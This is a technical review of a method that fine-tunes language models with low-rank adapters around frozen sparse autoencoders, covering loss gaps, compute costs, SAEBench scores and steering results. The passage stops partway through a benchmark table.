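# Low-rank adaptation of language models around frozen sparse autoencoders

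## The loss added when a sparse autoencoder is inserted into a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a short list of active entries, many of which a person can interpret. Researchers use SAEs to study what a model computes between its input and output. The rewritten activation only approximates the original, so a language model that runs on it predicts text less well. Most attempts to reduce this damage have changed the SAE. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it, using small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters.

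### The residual stream and its features

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector, called the residual stream, which has 2,304 entries in the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Every layer contains an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

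Reading such a vector one entry, or "neuron", at a time rarely works, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions holds at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model uses more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and a readout along one direction also picks up the features that overlap with it. The interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neuron axes.

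### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

An SAE searches for these directions without labels. Let $x$ be the activation of one token at one layer, with $d$ entries. The encoder maps it to a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder maps $z$ back to an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, which makes $z$ a sparse code. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space, given by a column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the few active latents, plus a constant. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "latent" for these learned entries to distinguish them from the features that the language model itself may use. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code.

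Early SAEs used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which zeroes negative values, and added a penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes. That penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed it by fixing the number of active latents directly. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries, zeroes the rest, and trains on the reconstruction loss alone:

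$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$ instead. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and the others become zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u\,H(u - \theta), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

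Here $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The count changes in jumps, so it provides no usable gradient for the thresholds, and training relies on an estimate of how the average loss changes with them. JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it.

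In both designs, a sparser code usually reconstructs the activation less accurately for a given dictionary size and training method. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee insight, however, since Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and the loss gap

To insert an SAE at some layer, one runs the language model up to that layer, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and lets all later layers run on the reconstruction. The standard measure of the resulting damage is cross-entropy loss, the average over tokens of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The loss gap is the difference

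$$L_{SAE} - L_{BASE}$$

between the model's loss with the SAE inserted and its loss without it.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50 nats per token, and inserting an SAE raises it to 2.60, a gap of 0.10. If a repair then lowers the loss with the SAE to 2.55, it has closed half the gap. A gap of 0.10 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is about 10 percent lower with the SAE than without it.

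KL divergence is a stricter comparison. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln (p_v / q_v)$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere, and it never goes below zero. The loss gap looks only at the token that came next, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. It can even turn negative. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports such cases in diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens: an SAE inserted at a shallow layer sometimes lowered the loss.

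Inserting an SAE usually increases the loss of an ordinary language model, often by around a tenth of a nat for a single SAE. Delisle and Tan (2026) call this increase the splice cost in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. With TopK SAEs of 64 active latents at the middle layer, they measured 0.081 nats for GPT-2, 0.089 for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 0.115 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. These SAEs were small and were trained on only five million tokens of activations, compared with at least four billion for the public Gemma Scope SAEs, so the figures give the rough size of the increase, not the smallest achievable.

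Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for measuring the added loss. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance in the activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction, and the SAEs left 33 percent of the remaining variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream add more loss than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the share of unexplained variance is similar. They suspect that even a large error in one sublayer's output changes the residual stream only slightly, while an error in the stream affects everything downstream.

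Some authors report "loss recovered" instead. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{BASE}}$$

where $L_{zero}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so the denominator is large and almost any SAE scores well. If $L_{zero}$ were 10.00 in the illustration above, closing half the gap would move the score only from 98.7 to 99.3 percent.

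Gao and colleagues made the same objection in 2024. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by the zeroing measure. Yet with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10 percent of its pretraining compute. This comparison became the standard way to convey the size of the problem. The difference looks large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest gap in nats corresponds to a large ratio of compute.

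### Why the gap matters

If a model's loss is higher when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, the SAE's latents leave out something the model uses. An explanation of the model's behavior in terms of those latents is then incomplete, even if each latent is easy to interpret. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) treats the model with its SAE inserted as a proxy for the original model. It bounds the original's expected loss by the sum of the proxy's measured loss, the average absolute difference between the two models' losses, and allowances for sampling error and for latents missing from a calibration set. The larger the difference in loss, the less the proxy establishes about the original. The paper reports informative bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but this is a weak test, since a bound counts as informative if it beats a predictor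 that gives every token the same probability.

The missing part is most visible in circuit studies, which trace how a behavior arises from latents acting on one another across layers. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wrote each activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

and kept the error $\epsilon(x)$ in the circuit as a node of its own. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small model, left 1 to 15 percent of the variance in these error nodes. On tasks that required the right verb form for a singular or plural subject, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit of single neurons needed around 1,500 to explain half. But when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance broke down. An error node is a whole activation vector with no interpretation attached, so part of the explanation consisted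 of unexplained material.

Leaving the errors out is impractical with ordinary SAEs because the added loss compounds when several are inserted. When Chen and colleagues inserted five SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, the loss rose to almost 10 nats, which is higher than that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency.

### Training a better autoencoder

The most common remedy is to train only the SAE, and only to reconstruct activations. Progress has come largely from the choice of activation function $\sigma$. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs beat ReLU SAEs at equal sparsity, and by more on the language model's loss than on reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK and often slightly better. Delisle and Tan instead subtract the dominant direction from the activation before passing it to the SAE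 and add it back afterwards, which lowered the loss gap by up to 44 percent at the same TopK setting.

A practical advantage of this approach is that the language model has to run only once, to produce the activations. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope and could then train many SAEs on them. They estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

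### End-to-end autoencoders

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that reconstruction is the wrong target, because a direction can carry a lot of variance but hardly affect the output. They found one such direction at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Scrambling the activations along it, at every position after the first, changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. A conventional SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, while one of their own SAEs had two latents in the same region.

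Their end-to-end SAE drops the reconstruction term. Training still changes only the SAE, and the language model stays frozen, but the objective compares outputs:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's next-token distribution and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE inserted. The second term penalizes large latents to keep the code sparse. At equal L0, the end-to-end SAE's loss gap was less than 45 percent of a conventional SAE's. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE reached a gap of about 0.145 nats with 28 active latents per token, compared with 69 for a conventional SAE.

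Training an SAE through the rest of the language model takes more computation than conventional training, because every step has to run the later layers forward and then carry gradients back through them. Stored activations do not supply those gradients. In GPT-2 small, training at layer 2 took 12 hours 24 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3 hours 45 minutes for a conventional SAE. At layer 10, with fewer layers left to run, it took 10 hours 12 minutes, compared with 5 hours 19 minutes.

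When an SAE is trained to match the model's output, the later layers may also reach the same prediction through a different computation, so that the latents describe something the original model does not do. Braun and colleagues saw signs of this. Activations after the end-to-end SAE were much further from the originals, and two SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different latents. They therefore tested a variant that also penalizes differences from the original activations at all later layers. This variant kept nearly all of the gain in sparsity, kept later activations much closer to the originals, and produced similar latents from different seeds.

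### Training the model and the autoencoder together

A more drastic option is to train both the language model and the SAE from scratch, so that the model develops activations that an SAE can reconstruct. Chen and colleagues identify two earlier projects that did this, one by Lai and Heimersheim and one by Lai and Huang. Lai and Heimersheim trained a toy model on Shakespeare, a character-level GPT-2 with 4 layers and a residual stream of width 64. They placed SAEs before and after every layer, aimed for an L0 near 10, and added the SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity losses to the model's ordinary training loss. They also divided each reconstruction loss by the size of the activations, because the model could otherwise have reduced the loss by shrinking the activations.

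They then trained new SAEs on ten pairs of finished models, with one model in each pair trained jointly with the added terms and the other without them. On most layers, the SAEs for the jointly trained models gave a smaller loss gap at the same sparsity. Results on layer 3 were unreliable, and the gap was sometimes larger. The jointly trained models also had a slightly lower loss without an SAE inserted, which may only be because the added terms reduced overfitting on a small corpus.

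Lai and Heimersheim acknowledged that, even outside their toy setting, a model trained to suit an SAE could pack several features into one latent, which would improve both L0 and the loss gap but make the model harder to interpret. They saw no evidence of this in the latents they examined. A more immediate problem is that joint training requires repeating a model's entire pretraining, so it doesn't help with models that already exist. Chen and colleagues instead start with a model and an SAE that have already been trained.

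## Training low-rank adapters around the frozen autoencoder, and the loss they recover

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model while keeping its original weight matrices fixed. It adds to each matrix a correction built from two thin matrices and trains only those two, so it trains far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every entry of the weight matrices. Chen and colleagues use these corrections to adjust a language model to the reconstructions of an existing SAE.

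### The training procedure

Take a frozen weight matrix $W$ that turns an input $h$ with $d_{in}$ entries into an output with $d_{out}$ entries. The adapter changes its output to

$$W h + A B h, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{out} \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{in}}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than either dimension of $W$. The product $AB$ has the same shape as $W$, but $B$ first compresses the input to $r$ numbers and $A$ then expands them to the size of the output. The correction therefore depends on at most $r$ independent directions in the input and changes the output along at most $r$ independent directions.

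The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze every weight of the language model and of the SAE.
2. Insert the SAE after the chosen layer.
3. Add a product $AB$ to each attention and MLP weight matrix in the layers chosen for adaptation.
4. Run a batch of text through the original model without the SAE, and through the adapted model with it.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, change $A$ and $B$ to reduce it, and repeat steps 4 and 5 on new text.

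LoRA training usually starts with one of the two thin matrices set to zero (Thinking Machines, *LoRA Without Regret*, 2025). Their product is then zero, so the adapted model starts with the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted, and any later improvement comes from the adapters.

The training target affects how to interpret the results. Chen and colleagues trained the adapters to minimize the KL divergence between the adapted model's predictions and the original's, mistakes included. This pushes the adapters toward undoing the SAE's damage and leaves much less room for ordinary learning from the text. If they had trained the adapters to predict the actual next token, the loss could have fallen because the model was learning the style and vocabulary of the training text, which is unrelated to the SAE. End-to-end SAEs also use the KL divergence as their target.

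After training, researchers can add $AB$ to $W$ permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can instead store the adapters separately and remove them to get the original model back. Thinking Machines points out that a single server can hold many adapters for one model, so a research group could keep a different set for each SAE it studies.

### The number of trainable parameters

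One MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B shows how small the adapters are. It connects the residual stream, with 2,304 entries, to the 9,216 entries of the MLP's inner layer. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 18,432 for the inner dimension, but that figure counts two parallel matrices together, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 9,216 for each. The full matrix has

$$2304 \times 9216 = 21{,}233{,}664$$

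entries. An adapter of rank 64 has

$$64 \times (2304 + 9216) = 737{,}280$$

or 3.5 percent as many.

Each layer of the model contains three MLP matrices of this size and four smaller attention matrices. At rank 64, adapters on all seven add about 3.2 million trainable parameters to the layer's 77.9 million frozen ones. Adapting all 26 layers adds 83 million trainable parameters, or 4.1 percent of the model's weights outside its vocabulary tables.

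The MLP adapters contain about 69 percent of these trainable parameters, and experiments on ordinary fine-tuning suggest that they matter most. In Thinking Machines' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 learned less than MLP adapters of rank 128, despite having almost the same number of parameters. Many earlier users of LoRA had adapted only the attention matrices.

### Adapter placement and sparsity

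The adapters can go on any layer of the model if the SAE is a TopK SAE. With a JumpReLU SAE, Chen and colleagues put them only on layers after the SAE, because adapters on earlier layers could change how many latents fire.

Suppose a latent in a JumpReLU SAE has a threshold of 1.0, and on some token its value before thresholding is 0.9, so it stays at zero. An adapter in an earlier layer could shift the activation slightly, raising the value to 1.1 so that the latent fires. If the extra latent improves the reconstruction, the KL divergence falls, and the training objective doesn't penalize the number of active latents. Across many tokens and latents, L0 could climb. Part of the drop in loss would then come from a less sparse code, which usually gives a lower loss even without adapters, so a comparison with the original SAE at its original L0 would be misleading. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ avoids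 this problem because it keeps at most 64 latents per token whatever the earlier layers do.

A second benefit of placing adapters only after the SAE is that the layers up to it are unchanged, so on any given text every latent has the same value as in the original model. With adapters on earlier layers, these values can change. Even a TopK SAE, which keeps the number of active latents fixed, may activate a different set.

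### Results on the Gemma Scope autoencoders

Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They trained adapters on 15 million tokens and varied the SAE's sparsity, width (the number of latents) and layer, as well as the adapters' rank and the size of the language model. They report that the adapters closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap in these settings. If an SAE increased the loss by 0.10 nats, the adapters would reduce that increase to between 0.045 and 0.07 nats.

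Fifteen million tokens is less than 0.4 percent of what Lieberum and colleagues used to train even their narrowest SAEs. They trained their widest, with about a million latents, on 16 billion tokens.

Differences between the settings are harder to interpret than the overall range because the SAEs start from different loss gaps. An SAE usually adds more loss if it has fewer active latents at a given width, or if it is narrower at a given L0. Suppose the adapters close 40 percent of a 0.20-nat gap for a very sparse SAE and 50 percent of a 0.08-nat gap for a less sparse one. They recover 0.08 nats for the first and 0.04 for the second, so the method looks twice as effective on the sparser SAE in nats but less effective in percent. A trend in nats may therefore reflect only the size of the initial gaps. Percentages correct for this, but they can still mislead if a poor SAE makes more of the kind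 of error that is easy to fix. For someone choosing an SAE, the useful number is the loss that remains after adaptation at a given L0.

SAEs at different depths also leave different numbers of layers to adapt. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE after layer 5 (counting from zero) leaves 20 layers for the adapters, which have about 64 million trainable parameters at rank 64. An SAE after layer 19 leaves six layers, with about 19 million parameters at the same rank. A better result at one depth could therefore come from the SAE there, from its starting gap, or from the number of layers left to adapt.

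A rough estimate of storage capacity indicates the rank above which more parameters should stop helping. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns about as well as full fine-tuning until the adapters run out of capacity. It cites earlier work putting a network's capacity at about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that ordinary text contains around 1 bit of information per token, so 15 million tokens hold about 15 million bits. With an SAE after layer 12, rank-64 adapters on the 13 later layers have 41.5 million parameters and could store about 83 million bits, while rank-1 adapters could store only 1.3 million. By this estimate, rank limits learning at the low end but probably not at 64. The estimate is loose because a full next-token distribution carries more information than the single token that came next, and because adapters that generalize do not have to memorize their training data.

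The comparison across model sizes runs up to Gemma-2-27B, which is the best evidence that the method isn't limited to small models. It is weaker evidence of a trend with size. Chen and colleagues describe the middle model as having 7 billion parameters, but Gemma Scope covers a 9-billion-parameter model and no 7-billion one. They also describe the SAEs in this comparison as 16,000 latents wide, but Lieberum and colleagues list SAEs for the 27B model only at a width of about 131,000, after layers 10, 22 and 34. The largest model was therefore probably tested with an SAE eight times as wide as the others, so any difference at 27B mixes the effects of model size and SAE width.

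### Speed compared with end-to-end autoencoders

End-to-end SAEs are the obvious rival to the adapters. Chen and colleagues measured how long each approach took to reach the same loss with the SAE inserted. Two of their comparisons mark the extremes:

| Model | Loss reached (nats) | SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours | 20 |
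| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours | 2.2 |

Across all the losses compared, the adapters were 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma-2-2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B. The Gemma row is therefore the most favorable result for its model, and the Llama row is the least favorable for its model.

Chen and colleagues do not state explicitly what the hours include. The Gemma figures suggest that they cover training a conventional SAE from scratch to one of a series of checkpoints, spaced at every 10 percent of its training, plus a short run for the adapters. If so, the table understates the advantage for anyone who downloads a finished SAE, because someone else would already have spent most of the 12 hours training it.

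The other uncertainty is that the comparison may overstate the adapters' advantage, because Chen and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for end-to-end training and stopped before it had converged. A badly chosen learning rate can easily multiply the time training takes to reach a given loss. In the GPT-2 small experiments by Braun and colleagues, an end-to-end run took about two to three times as long as a conventional one. If the ratio is similar in Gemma-2-2B, the extra work of running the later layers explains only a small part of a twentyfold difference. Much of the rest would have to come from slow progress per token, which tuning might improve.

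End-to-end training also reached a lower final loss on Llama-3.2-1B, at 2.67 nats compared with 2.70 for the adapters. This small difference means the typical probability of the correct token was about 3 percent higher, and it might have grown with more training. The timing results therefore support using the adapters to reach a moderate loss quickly, but they don't establish which method would reach a lower loss with ample compute.

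*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that briefly fine-tuning a conventional SAE using the model's output, at the end of the SAE's training, also reduces the loss gap substantially with little extra compute. This takes less compute than training an SAE end-to-end from scratch.

### Speed compared with training from scratch

In a footnote, Chen and colleagues estimate that their method is about $10^7$ times faster than training the language model from scratch, which joint training of a model and its SAE requires. Dividing the 6 trillion pretraining tokens by the 15 million used to train the adapters gives a factor of $4 \times 10^5$. Dividing by the share of parameters that are trained gives the remaining factor of roughly 25 to 30.

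Both parts are overstated. The 2B version of Gemma 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Gemma 2*. The figure of 6 trillion may come from Google's *Model Page* (2024), which gives it for the first generation of Gemma. Using 2 trillion, the token ratio is about $1.3 \times 10^5$, and the footnote's method gives about $4 \times 10^6$.

The division by the trainable share is the larger error, because computation still passes through the frozen weights. For each token, full training uses a weight matrix in three operations of equal cost:

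- computing the layer's output
- carrying the gradient back to the layer's input
- computing the gradient for the matrix itself

LoRA avoids only the last of these and adds a little work for $A$ and $B$. Thinking Machines calculates that it therefore needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. For the Gemma matrix above, full training takes 63.7 million multiply-and-add operations per token and LoRA at rank 64 takes 44.7 million, or 70 percent. Training only 3.5 percent of the parameters thus reduces the computation per token by a factor of about 1.4, while the footnote's method would give a factor of nearly 30.

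Even that reduction can disappear, because the KL target also requires the original model's predictions. Running the original model adds 21.2 million operations for the same matrix, bringing the total to 65.9 million, slightly more than full training. Layers before the SAE need much less computation if they have no adapters, because both models share their output and no gradient has to pass back through them. For an SAE in the middle of the model with adapters only on later layers, the average computation per token is around 68 percent of that for full training.

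Adaptation therefore uses roughly 130,000 to 200,000 times less computation than pretraining, depending on where the adapters sit. This saving is 50 to 80 times smaller than the published estimate, and it assumes that the SAE already exists. Training an SAE first, by running the model on 4 billion tokens, would reduce the saving to a factor of a few thousand. Either saving makes adaptation practical for a model that few research groups could afford to retrain.

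### Several autoencoders at once

When a model contains several SAEs, it computes the second SAE's input from the first one's imperfect reconstruction, so that input differs from the activations the second SAE was trained on. The third SAE's input carries the errors of both.

Chen and colleagues trained one set of adapters around several SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B. The adapters lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs inserted, and from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven.

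Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain about what comes next. With three SAEs, the adapters lowered perplexity from about 35 to 12. With seven, they lowered it from about 2,500 to 16, which turned a model that was useless for predicting text back into a working language model. Going from three SAEs to seven raised the loss by 4.28 nats without adapters and by 0.33 nats with them.

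Before adaptation, inserting five SAEs raised the loss more than inserting seven did, so the increase must depend on which SAEs are inserted and where, as well as on how many. An adapter between two SAEs also changes the second one's input, which can change how sparse its code is. Unless the later SAEs use TopK, L0 has to be measured again after adaptation to check that the code is still as sparse as it was.

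These results are most relevant to circuit studies, because an adapted model that works with seven SAEs and no error nodes might allow a circuit made only of latents at those layers. Chen and colleagues did not trace such a circuit. Average loss over ordinary text is a coarse guide to whether they could have done so, since a model can predict most tokens well and still fail at a specific task, such as matching a verb to a distant subject.

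## Effects on features, steering and downstream tasks

Adapters placed only after the SAE leave its latents' activations unchanged, so they can alter only a latent's effect on the model's output. Labels based on the text that activates a latent remain valid, but researchers have to repeat any measurement of what happens when the latent is switched off.

With adapters on every layer, a latent may also respond to different text than it did before, so labels from before adaptation need checking. Chen and colleagues put adapters on every layer for their main test of the latents.

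### SAEBench scores

That test used SAEBench, a suite of eight measures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built it because SAEs that reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity do not reliably do better on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues reported five of the measures:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognize a concept, such as the profession described in a biography, from only a few latents. High accuracy with one latent means that this latent tracks the concept closely.
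- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier trained on a biased sample, for example only male professors and female nurses, so that it relies partly on gender. Zeroing the latents most closely tied to gender should make it more accurate on balanced data. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents that matter most for recognizing one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the others.
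- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent from text that activates it, then use the description to predict which other passages will activate it.
- Absorption measures how far specific latents have taken over part of a general one's role. A latent for words starting with S, for instance, may fail to fire on a few such words because other latents cover them.

The comparison covers a single TopK SAE with 18,432 latents, placed after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with and without rank-64 adapters in the model.

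| Measure | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, average | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| SCR, average | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| SCR, best setting | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

All five measures depend only on activations at the SAE's own layer. Adapters placed only after the SAE would therefore leave every score unchanged, apart from random variation in the evaluation. The gains must come from adapting earlier layers, so they don't carry over to the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, where only later layers have adapters.

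Two other SAEBench measures do run the later layers. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact while preserving related ones, such as moving Paris to Japan but keeping its language French. The unlearning measure tests whether dangerous biological knowledge can be removed. Chen and colleagues left out RAVEL because SAEBench did not yet include it, and unlearning because its developers recommend it only for instruction-tuned models.

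The full results for SCR and TPP show how much the gains depend on the number of latents zeroed:

| Latents zeroed | SCR, original | SCR, adapted | TPP, original | TPP, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.327 | 0.336 | 0.039 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.128 | 0.184 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.194 | 0.266 |
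| 500 | 0.325 | 0.342 | 0.372 | 0.412 |

The original model gets its best SCR score with 50 latents, and the adapted model with 100. The two models tie at 50 latents, but at 100 the adapted model scores 0.526 and the original 0.400. Without the 100-latent setting, the average SCR gain falls from 0.025 to 0.008. The TPP gain is more consistent, appearing at all seven settings.

Some of these differences are within the benchmark's own noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For two single runs to differ reliably at the 95 percent level, the gap has to exceed about 3.9 times the standard deviation between runs. The closest match to the SAE in question is a 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer, for which this rule gives the following thresholds:

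| Measure | Gain from adapters | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 100 latents | 0.126 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 100 latents | 0.072 | 0.094 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.028 | 0.016 |

The sparse probing result is borderline because the threshold rises to 0.035 for an SAE with 65,000 latents. The gain also falls to 0.001 when the probe uses two latents and to zero when it uses five.

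Repeating the evaluation measures only part of the uncertainty, because training also adds noise. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each. On one-latent sparse probing and several SCR and TPP settings, a different variant scored best for each seed. A small gain measured with one SAE and one set of adapters could easily come from the particular training run.

SCR and TPP may also be poor measures of quality, and Chanin recommends against using either. Chanin tested them on synthetic activations built from known features, which made it possible to measure how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. SCR with 100 latents, the setting where adapters gave the largest gain, had a correlation of −0.15 with this recovery. TPP with 500 latents had a correlation of 0.60, but this rose to 0.71 when the test used features that the SAE was too small to learn.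 On Gemma-2-2B, both scores at 500 latents fell as SAEs trained for longer.

TPP scores are also hard to compare when the language model changes. Karvonen and colleagues found higher TPP scores for SAEs trained on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B than for SAEs trained on the finished model. They warn against comparing TPP across models, because the classifiers start from different accuracies. Part of the adapted Gemma's gain could therefore come from differences in the classifiers, although the adapted model is far closer to the original than a random network is to a trained one.

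The nearly unchanged interpretability score suggests that the latents are still about as easy to describe, but their meanings could have changed because SAEBench writes new descriptions at each evaluation. Running the same text through both models and correlating each latent's activations would check this more directly. A high score is also weak evidence that latents are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions containing frozen random components, and according to Chanin, the random baselines matched the trained SAEs on automated interpretability and sparse probing.

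### Steering with individual latents

None of the five measures tests how a latent affects the next token, so Chen and colleagues added a steering experiment. Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, to make some kind of output more or less likely. They steered along the direction $v$ of a single latent:

$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha (x \cdot v)\, v$$

Since $v$ has length 1, $x \cdot v$ is the component of the activation along $v$, and the operation multiplies that component by $1 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, a component of 3 becomes 9. An activation with no component along $v$ does not change, so steering should mainly affect text that already involves the concept.

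The evaluation follows *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024), which found that steering could succeed on a multiple-choice question and fail when the model answered the same question freely. The paper proposed measuring how steering changes the likelihood the model assigns to texts that match the desired behavior and to texts that don't. It compared steering methods on one model, whereas Chen and colleagues applied one method to the original and adapted models.

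The experiment covered four latents, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts of about twelve words on each topic. The unrelated texts were Arabic tweets, medical facts, recipes, Shakespeare quotations and legal passages. Chen and colleagues measured the change in average log-likelihood over 500 examples, on a scale where the values before steering ran from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more steering raised the likelihood in the adapted model than in the original, with 90 percent confidence intervals:

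| Latent | Text on the topic | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.86 (0.04 to 1.68) | −0.84 (−1.27 to −0.41) |
| San Francisco | 0.97 (0.21 to 1.73) | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.26) |
| Donald Trump | 2.50 (1.94 to 3.06) | 0.20 (−0.20 to 0.60) |
| Covid-19 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.69) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |

Steering worked better in the adapted model for all four latents, without a clear increase in side effects. Only the Trump result is large relative to its uncertainty, and it is still only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. At the more usual 95 percent level, the machine learning interval would include zero, running from about −0.12 to 1.84, and the San Francisco interval would start at about 0.06. The intervals cover variation between texts but not between latents, and four latents are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

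Two details of the setup make the cause of the improvement harder to identify. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model, using the medical facts to limit side effects, so the adapted model may have been steered more strongly. They also do not specify which layers had adapters. The Covid-19 latent is number 17,811, which rules out a 16,384-latent SAE but fits the 18,432-latent one from the SAEBench test. If they reused that SAE with adapters on all layers, the improvement could come from a larger component along $v$ as well as from a stronger response in later layers.

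### General capabilities

Chen and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 models of three sizes on MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The scores are percentages, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points:

| Test and model | SAE | SAE with adapters | Original | Adapters, no SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2B | 44.2 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
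| MMLU, 9B | 64.2 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
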